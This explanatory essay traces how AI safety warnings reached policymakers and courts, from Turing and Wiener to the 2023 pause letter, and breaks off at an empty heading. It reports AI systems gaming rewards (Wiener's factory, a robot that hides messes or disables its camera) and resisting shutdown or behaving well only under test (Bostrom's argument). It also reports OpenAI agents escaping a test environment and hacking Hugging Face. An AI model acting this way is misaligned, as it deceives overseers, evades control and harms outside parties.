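# How AI safety warnings reached governments and courts, and what that changed

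## What the warnings claim, and what it means to be on an agenda

AI safety warnings are public claims that frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day and the few companies that build them) could cause mass harm or escape human control. For decades such claims had little effect on governments. In October 2016 a White House committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) "should have little impact on current policy". The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had made its own submission to the government. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more capable models. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy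 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups relied partly on the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might someday destroy humanity.

The technology changed a great deal between those two dates, and so did the way concerns about it reach people with the power to act. To follow that second change, a reader needs to know what the warnings claim and how a government or court comes to take up a subject. The claims need explaining because the term "AI risk" covers arguments that rest on different evidence.

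### Misuse, loss of control and racing

The misuse claim concerns people with harmful intentions. Killing at scale or shutting down a power grid takes skills that few people have, and that scarcity has protected everyone else. A model that writes attack software or talks a user through making a pathogen makes those skills easier to acquire for anyone who can get past its safeguards. The argument doesn't depend on the AI system's goals. People mostly disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn from textbooks, and whether defenders gain as much from the same tools. Those who reject the rest of the safety case often accept this part. In a 2016 comment that MIRI excerpted, Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of the technology, but urged scrutiny of the ways humans could use it harmfully, through error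 or malice.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing out every rule of behaviour. The reward only approximates what they want, so the model can learn to collect it in ways nobody intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed this problem ("reward hacking") in his submission to the White House, with the example of a system that causes problems in order to earn a reward for solving them. He also listed the difficulty of interrupting such a system. A system working towards a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so it has an incentive to resist. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A weak misaligned system that resists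 correction is a nuisance, but people lose control of one that is capable enough to succeed.

Most of the dispute is about "capable enough". Warnings of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, are about systems far more capable than today's. Writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, Stephen Smith told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to speak in alarming terms about a risk that nobody could quantify. But Smith also wrote that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. He attributed the danger to software's ability to act faster and more widely than people can monitor.

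Smith's version does not require superintelligence, and an incident in July 2026 illustrates it. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is good evidence that safeguards can fail without any person directing the failure, but much weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, because OpenAI could still investigate and publish an account of what went wrong.

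The warning about racing is a claim about incentives. Suppose two companies would both rather spend six more months on testing than release early. A company that waits alone loses customers and investors to its rival, and a company whose rival waits gains by going first. Each therefore does better by releasing early whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Smith's example was high-speed trading, where firms already ran an "arms race" to make decisions as quickly as possible, and he suggested that the government consider limits on speed and scale in some settings. Racing does harm indirectly, by leaving less time for the testing and safeguards that might prevent misuse or loss of control. The argument doesn't assume superintelligence either. It is weaker if a company expects to pay for the disasters it causes, because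 that expectation would slow it down. If other people would bear most of the cost, a company that slows down by itself achieves little, and the remedy has to bind every competitor at once. Governments are the obvious bodies to impose such a remedy, but they can also race each other. The Trump administration, for example, has favoured rapid development in order to stay ahead of China, according to Boston 25 News.

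### How a subject gets onto an agenda

Political scientists use "agenda" for the list of subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, is the standard account. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he based it on 23 case studies and 247 interviews, conducted from 1976 to 1979 with people who dealt with federal health and transport policy.

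*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews Kingdon's model and its critics. The model has three "streams": problems, proposals and politics. Problems are conditions that officials have come to regard as theirs to fix. Proposals are drafted and refined by specialists whether or not anyone in power is interested. Politics includes elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. The streams run largely independently, so a proposal can circulate for years without a problem to attach it to, and an election can bring in sympathetic officials who have no workable proposal. Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a brief "policy window", usually because someone Kingdon called a "policy entrepreneur" joins them.

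He opened his book with the story of health maintenance organisations, an American form of prepaid medical care, which *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells. In the early 1970s Congress faced several healthcare problems and had several proposed solutions, none of which quite fitted. The head of one policy group knew of the idea of private, competing health insurers. He linked it to the problem while officials were looking for an answer, and it was adopted.

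The 2016 submissions show that AI safety specialists had little to offer officials beyond research proposals. Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, and Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, asked for public funding of work on AI systems that learn what their users want. Apart from Smith's remark about limiting speed and scale, the excerpts contain few rules that an agency could have applied. The White House committee, in turn, recommended research.

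Signé reports a long-running doubt about whether Kingdon's model yields testable hypotheses or only describes what happened, and a policy window is easier to recognise after it has closed. The model also treats the streams as more separate than they are in technology policy. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé summarises, describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that operate in every stream at once by drawing attention to some problems at the expense of others, presenting their own platforms as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. With AI the overlap goes further, because some of the people issuing the warnings run the companies the warnings are about.

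### Focusing events

A problem that experts have described for years may not reach the agenda until an event draws attention to it. Kingdon called this a focusing event, and he let the term cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018), who studies the politics of disasters, argued that this was too broad. He had offered a tighter definition in 1997, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) reproduce in *During Disaster*. Under that definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract.

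*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples and finds that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Changing the law is harder. DeLeo and colleagues compare two American cases. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention, but they seldom lead to new policy because the issue is so divisive that rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the cause and the solution. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite also suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of the problem has to accumulate first.

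An open letter about the risk of human extinction does not meet Birkland's definition, because the harm it describes would fall on everyone rather than on a definable area or community. The steady improvement of AI models does not meet it either, because it is not sudden. DeLeo and colleagues judged the COVID-19 pandemic a poor fit for a similar reason, since it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts. The Hugging Face intrusion fits much better. DeLeo and colleagues also observe that those responsible for a disaster benefit when they can present it as unforeseeable, because blame then shifts from human failings to chance. A company whose leaders have spent years predicting catastrophe will find that hard to do.

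AI had focusing events well before anyone in government worried much about superintelligence. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance with shifts in policy, including the pushback against a visa-processing algorithm used by British officials and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. AI can therefore be high on an agenda while warnings about catastrophe are absent from it. The influence of public attention can also depend on which aspect of AI people are discussing. Signé cites research by Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people were discussing the economy, but not when they were discussing ethics.

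### Discussion, adoption and enforcement

Talk is the easiest of these to get and to count. DeLeo and colleagues measured the congressional agenda by how often diseases came up in the *Congressional Record*, the log of what members say on the floor. A high count shows that members are talking, but adoption requires a formal act, such as a vote, a signature or a published rule, and different people control it. Herweg and colleagues (2015), in a revision of Kingdon that Signé describes, therefore separate an "agenda window", which ends in a proposal, from a "decision window", in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal is adopted. Many ideas become proposals but are not adopted.

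Enforcement comes later still, when someone with legal authority checks what a company does and imposes a consequence if it breaks the rule. The figures people quote most often for AI policy don't measure enforcement. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which separates how AI policy forms and how officials decide from what those decisions deliver, reports that American states had one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024. These figures count adopted laws and don't show how many concern catastrophic risk, or whether any company has changed its conduct because of them. States can also undo a law they have adopted, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI Act in May 2026. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many new disaster laws do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

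### What a court can take up

A legislative committee can hold a hearing on almost any subject, or ignore one for as long as it likes. Judges, by contrast, deal only with the disputes that parties bring to them, and they must rule on any properly filed claim, even if only to dismiss it. That makes courts attractive to people whom legislators have turned away. Political scientists call going to another institution for a better reception "venue shopping", a term that Signé traces to Baumgartner and Jones (1991).

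It is hard to get a court to hear a warning about AI, as *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, illustrates. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer, had tried without success to get AI safety legislation introduced in Hawaii. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, that would keep the company's products out of the state until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. In his Scientific American article *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he appealed to a moral and legal obligation towards children and grandchildren. In court, however, he had to establish standing, the right to bring the case at all. Federal law requires a plaintiff to show that he has suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the injury is traceable to the defendant's conduct,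 and that a ruling could remedy it.

Hunt's case failed at the outset. The court italicised the verbs in his complaint, which said that jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian culture and defence infrastructure "might" suffer. Warnings are naturally phrased this way, but the legal test requires an injury that is "certainly impending", and the court found a chain of possibilities instead. It also found nothing to show that Hunt would suffer differently from any other resident, and held that his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake. In the court's view, even a complete victory would have changed little, because other companies could still have offered comparable systems in Hawaii. This is the racing problem again, since an order against one competitor does not stop the others.

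The court never decided whether Hunt was right about the danger. It noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, dismissed the case in September 2025, and gave him leave to amend four of his five claims. It also quoted Judge Vince Chhabria, who had told the plaintiffs in an earlier case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". But *Cousart* was chiefly about personal data (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*), and Chhabria was objecting to a 204-page complaint with so many asides that he could hardly find the legal claims.

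Before a judge can act on a warning, the person who brings it has to recast it in legal terms. They must present possible harm to humanity as an injury to an identifiable plaintiff, preferably one that has already occurred. They must turn a moral objection into a recognised claim such as public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a community. Executives' statements about extinction, which move an audience by frightening it, become evidence of what a company knew. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, in its complaint against OpenAI, also cites the "AI arms race" as a motive for the harms it alleges.

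Legislatures can make it easier to get a hearing in court, even through a law passed years earlier for another purpose. Hunt had relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases although the effect on global warming was uncertain. The Hawaii court said that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, and that no statute gave Hunt a comparable right.

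The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 did so under California's unfair competition law. They alleged breaches of the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI and claimed they were injured by diverting resources from other work. The federal standing test that defeated Hunt does not apply in California state courts. But a judge who reaches the merits will decide whether five companies broke a business statute, and will consider the possible end of civilisation only as far as it bears on that question.

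## From scattered warnings to people near government, 1951 to 2022

Decades before anyone asked a court or legislature to act, scientists warned that machines could escape human control. Later warnings repeat their arguments, often incompletely, so this section discusses the early texts one at a time.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised the subject in 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he described computers that learn and improve, and concluded that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this line near the start of a timeline of such arguments. According to *Mocking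 AI Panic*, Turing thought the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of a nearer danger. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone has understood what it is doing. He started from machines that learned to play checkers. After each batch of games, such a machine changed the weight it gave to features like the number of pieces, based on which weightings had gone with wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand everything the machine did, but worried that understanding takes time. He compared its operator, who can reach the switch but doesn't know that he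 should use it, to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but whose body no longer tells him what position he is in.

Wiener also warned that a machine could follow its instructions and produce a result its owner didn't want. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that controls nuclear weapons can't learn from real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener advised anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt to make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now call this kind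 of failure reward hacking, and it requires neither malice nor superhuman intelligence.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from them. Samuel was right that everything in the program came from its rules and its games. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it still ruins its owner by following his instructions. Later writers saw the danger in the subsidiary intentions Samuel had described, because a harmless instruction can lead a system to adopt an intermediate aim that the person who gave the instruction would have forbidden.

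I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument about speed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

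MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation from Good there, but his sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as an excerpt on the reading site Bookmate shows. Alignment research, the effort to prevent misaligned systems, is largely an attempt to meet that condition. Despite the danger, Good opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. *I. J. Good*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI's catalogue of such predictions, marks that forecast as failed, though the error in timing does not undermine his argument.

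### The Singularity Institute and *Superintelligence*

For a generation after Good, the argument appeared mostly in science fiction and the work of a few essayists. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later renamed itself MIRI. He at first wanted to hasten superintelligence but changed his mind within a few years. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

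Good had not worked out how much each round of improvement would yield, and Yudkowsky later called this an open problem. The yield determines whether the total gain levels off. Suppose that a system's first redesign of itself adds 10 units of ability, and that each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 units. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. *r* can also change over time, falling if the easy improvements come first and rising if a smarter system also finds better ways of doing research. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. People who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could both accept Good's definition and still disagree about *r*.

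Yudkowsky's readers were mainly online. Bostrom took the case to academics and the wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). His core argument runs as follows.

1. Machines can in principle exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and someone will probably build one that does.
2. Intelligence does not fix a system's goals. A machine could be brilliant at planning and still want only to make paperclips.
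3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Systems with very different goals would therefore share these intermediate aims, and would have a reason to resist people who tried to correct them.
4. If ability grows quickly enough, the first such system could gain a decisive lead before anyone was able to respond.
5. A system that foresees this has reason to behave well while it is still weak, so good behaviour under test does not prove that its goals are safe.
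6. People therefore have to solve the problem of control before they build the system, because they may not get a second attempt.

The second step establishes only that a superintelligence could have harmful goals. It leaves open whether companies' training methods would produce one that does. The fourth step adds the most urgency to the argument, but it had the least evidence behind it. If improvement is gradual, people can study and correct the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book in the journal *Futures* and called it a "must-read" that was clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject (Brundage 2015). He later led policy research at OpenAI.

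### How the subject gained scientific standing

A philosopher's book did not make the subject respectable among people who built AI systems. In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. As *Mocking AI Panic* recounts, they wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet the people who had been warning about AI.

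The open letter that came out of the meeting was much milder than the article. It called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, with an attached list of topics from employment and law to the control of very advanced systems. A scientist who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign without embarrassment, and thousands of people signed, including leading figures at the companies that later built frontier AI. The letter is therefore good evidence that safety had become an acceptable research topic, but not that the signatories expected a disaster.

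Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it announced grants to 37 projects, so university researchers could now win money for safety work. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a nonprofit that cited the danger of advanced AI as one of its reasons for existing and promised to develop the technology for the benefit of humanity. Musk later sued OpenAI over that promise.

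*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the technical paper that engineers took up, came out in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI and two universities, used a robot that cleans houses to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It might cheat at its task. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from a factory floor into an office where they are dangerous. It might also need human judgement about which stray objects to throw away more often than people can supply it. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces the list of problems.

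To illustrate the cheating case with invented numbers, suppose the robot loses one point at the end of every minute for each mess its camera sees. A room contains ten messes, and the robot can clean one a minute. If it cleans, it sees nine messes after the first minute, eight after the second and none after the tenth, so it loses 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 points. If it switches off the camera at the start, it loses nothing. A training method that selects the highest-scoring behaviour will favour switching off the camera as soon as the robot happens to try it.

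If the designers forbid the robot to disable its camera, it can score well by covering the messes with something it can't see through. If they let people report new messes and deduct points for those, the robot does better by hiding when people are around. Each repair closes one shortcut, and only after the designers have thought of it. Wiener's factory owner had made the same mistake with his bottles. Amodei and his colleagues described the mistake in a form that an engineer could reproduce on a small system in an afternoon, without mentioning a machine's will or the end of humanity.

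This made the problem respectable but also made it seem minor. The owner of a cheating robot can unplug it, and nothing in the example corresponds to Bostrom's third step.

### The American position in 2016

The paper reached the White House within months. Its first author, Amodei, spoke at one of the five public workshops that officials held that year, and several other speakers cited it. The National Science and Technology Council reproduced the five problems and summed them up as the question of how to give intelligent machines common sense. That summary fits the robot with the wet mop but not the robot that covers up messes, which may know what its owner wanted and score more by doing something else. Officials repeated the examples, but their summary left out the part that worried the people who wrote about superintelligence.

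A subcommittee with members from more than a dozen departments and agencies prepared the report, and a public request for information drew 161 responses. In the covering letter, the President's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match the full range of human abilities within 20 years. A footnote added that an intelligence explosion might not be possible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level.

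The committee concluded that superintelligence should barely affect current policy, because the best policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and pay for research into longer-term ones. In 2016 this was reasonable, since research was most of what the worried specialists were asking for. The argument fails once somebody proposes a measure that is worth adopting only if the fears are justified, such as a licence for training the largest models or an order to stop, because officials then have to form a view on the danger itself.

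The committee recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies work together towards a mature field of safety engineering, but it placed no duty on developers. MIRI still called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended research. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that officials had likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and suspected them of understating that promise to avoid alarming the public. Mlot (2016) covered the report for the technology magazine PCMag under a headline that told readers not to worry about killer robots. In December the White House published the follow-up study that officials had promised, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which was about jobs and the disruption of millions of Americans' livelihoods.

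### Donors and think tanks

Between 2016 and 2022, the number of people whose job was to put the warnings into terms governments use changed more than the warnings themselves. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers will do the most good. Many of them had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both.

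The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a research group on AI governance inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and an independent nonprofit in 2021. GovAI applied political science to some questions that Bostrom had raised as philosophy, including how states and companies might behave in an AI race. It also gave young researchers a career path into policy work when few universities offered one.

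The largest investment was in Washington. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). In *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university called it the biggest centre of its kind in the country. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Seven years earlier, while running the Singularity Institute, he had compiled the timeline that starts with Turing. By contrast, CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, was a former assistant director of national intelligence who had led the American intelligence community's research agency, as Muehlhauser (2019) noted in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

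Open Philanthropy then recommended another $8 million in general support for CSET, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. Together with the first grant, these total almost $102 million, consistent with the more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 that CSET announced. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant, for instance, was $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity.

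Open Philanthropy filed CSET's founding grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", while CSET described its subject as the national and international security implications of emerging technology. The descriptions are compatible but would appeal to different readers. An official in 2019 with no interest in superintelligence might badly want to know about advanced computing or China's AI programme, and CSET had people who could tell him. In Kingdon's terms, the centre added people to the stream of proposals. The specialists who worried about AI had offered the White House research topics in 2016, and by 2021 they had colleagues who knew how export rules are written.

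### First official traces

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was a member. The report was mainly about competition with China, and on that subject the commissioners urged the government to go faster. But they also asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In 1960 Wiener had described the kind of machine that would make such a commitment necessary.

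The British government went further in words. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a misaligned system as capable as a person in every area. Officials also promised to work with researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The White House committee had set such concerns aside in 2016 as a matter for research, but five years later Britain, which had one of the larger AI industries, accepted them as a government responsibility.

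These passages were a small part of two long documents, neither of which imposed a duty on any company. They show that the people who edit government documents had left the idea in. That was a real change from how it was treated in 2016, though a much smaller one than a law. Matheny's seat on the commission shows how people who had worked with donors' money came to take part in official deliberations. He joined the Biden White House later in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, in 2022.

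### Fellows in Congress and the dispute about influence

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, took the more direct route of paying people to work inside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. A Horizon co-founder and a senior director had worked at CSET.

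In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Politico found that three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to draft AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

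The critics made several complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Others told Politico that attention to distant dangers would divert Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, objected to licensing. In remarks repeated in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, she argued that only a few rich companies could meet the conditions, so licensing would entrench the firms to which Open Philanthropy had ties. One of those firms was OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had granted $30 million in 2017.

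Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy before setting up their own organisation, so the separation was recent. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and doesn't select for ideology, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

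The reporting established that the fellows were there and who paid for them, but it is much weaker on what they changed. The Examiner's best example is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not reply when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped write it, and people worried about China's military wanted such restrictions for their own reasons. The sums were also modest by Washington standards. By Lazzaro's account, five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But dollar totals probably understate a fellowship's influence, because a fellow is already in the office when a senator wants something explained, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Stretton's complaint holds even if every fellow acted in good faith, because the donor's choice of which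 expertise to subsidise affects which questions get asked.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton examined how people in the field come to agree on what counts as knowledge. They traced the field's core ideas to effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and found that four channels developed and spread them: online communities that include career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. According to Princeton CITP's summary for a talk by Ahmed, this secures them a continuing voice in the debate. The Princeton group was concerned that moral conviction and factual claims had fused, and that the result was gaining influence over how governments respond to the harms of AI.

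This criticism affects how much weight an official should give to a consensus, but not whether the warnings are true. Wiener's argument about the bottle factory is as good or as bad as it was in 1960, whoever pays to have it repeated. But a hundred experts who have read the same forums and competed for the same prizes provide less evidence than a hundred who reached the same view separately. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which covers the field closely, concedes part of the point. It suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

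The best reply is that some of those who came to share the concern were already known for other work. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, endorsed Russell's book *Human Compatible*, about machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend". Open Philanthropy had by then paid for safety research at Russell's university and at Bengio's institute. But both men were leading figures in AI well before that money arrived, so it can't explain their standing. Governments would want to hear from scientists of that standing once the public began to pay attention.

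## The public warnings of 2023

The public began to pay attention after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Officials could now see for themselves what a language model could do, for example by asking it to draft a speech, instead of relying on a think tank to explain. ChatGPT only partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It appeared suddenly, and policymakers discovered it at the same time as everyone else, but it had not harmed any particular community. People who had been warning about AI for years now had an audience, and after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023, they could also point to a specific system.

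### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published at the end of March, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose it if the companies didn't agree quickly.

The Future of Life Institute quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now."

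Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Bengio signed too, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The letter leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it.

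The letter had two weaknesses that were obvious from the start. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked, the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Legislators later took up this idea as the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The other weakness was the length of the pause. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer. If so, the pause would have ended before the rules meant to make it safe to resume were in place.

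No company paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance.

The subject came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records a reporter saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asking whether it would. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, identifies him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy that the administration had published the previous October. She mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange. Doocy then read out a prediction that Yudkowsky, an expert at MIRI,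 had made in Time magazine that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The room laughed. Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre thanked him "for the drama" and moved on.

Her answer is a good example of how an administration first handles an unfamiliar warning. She cited the AI document she had, the Blueprint, although it had been written for different problems. Others in government responded more directly. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit. In the week of the letter, the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop new GPT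 releases. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that summer, but into data security and false statements about people.

### Hinton's resignation and the May hearing

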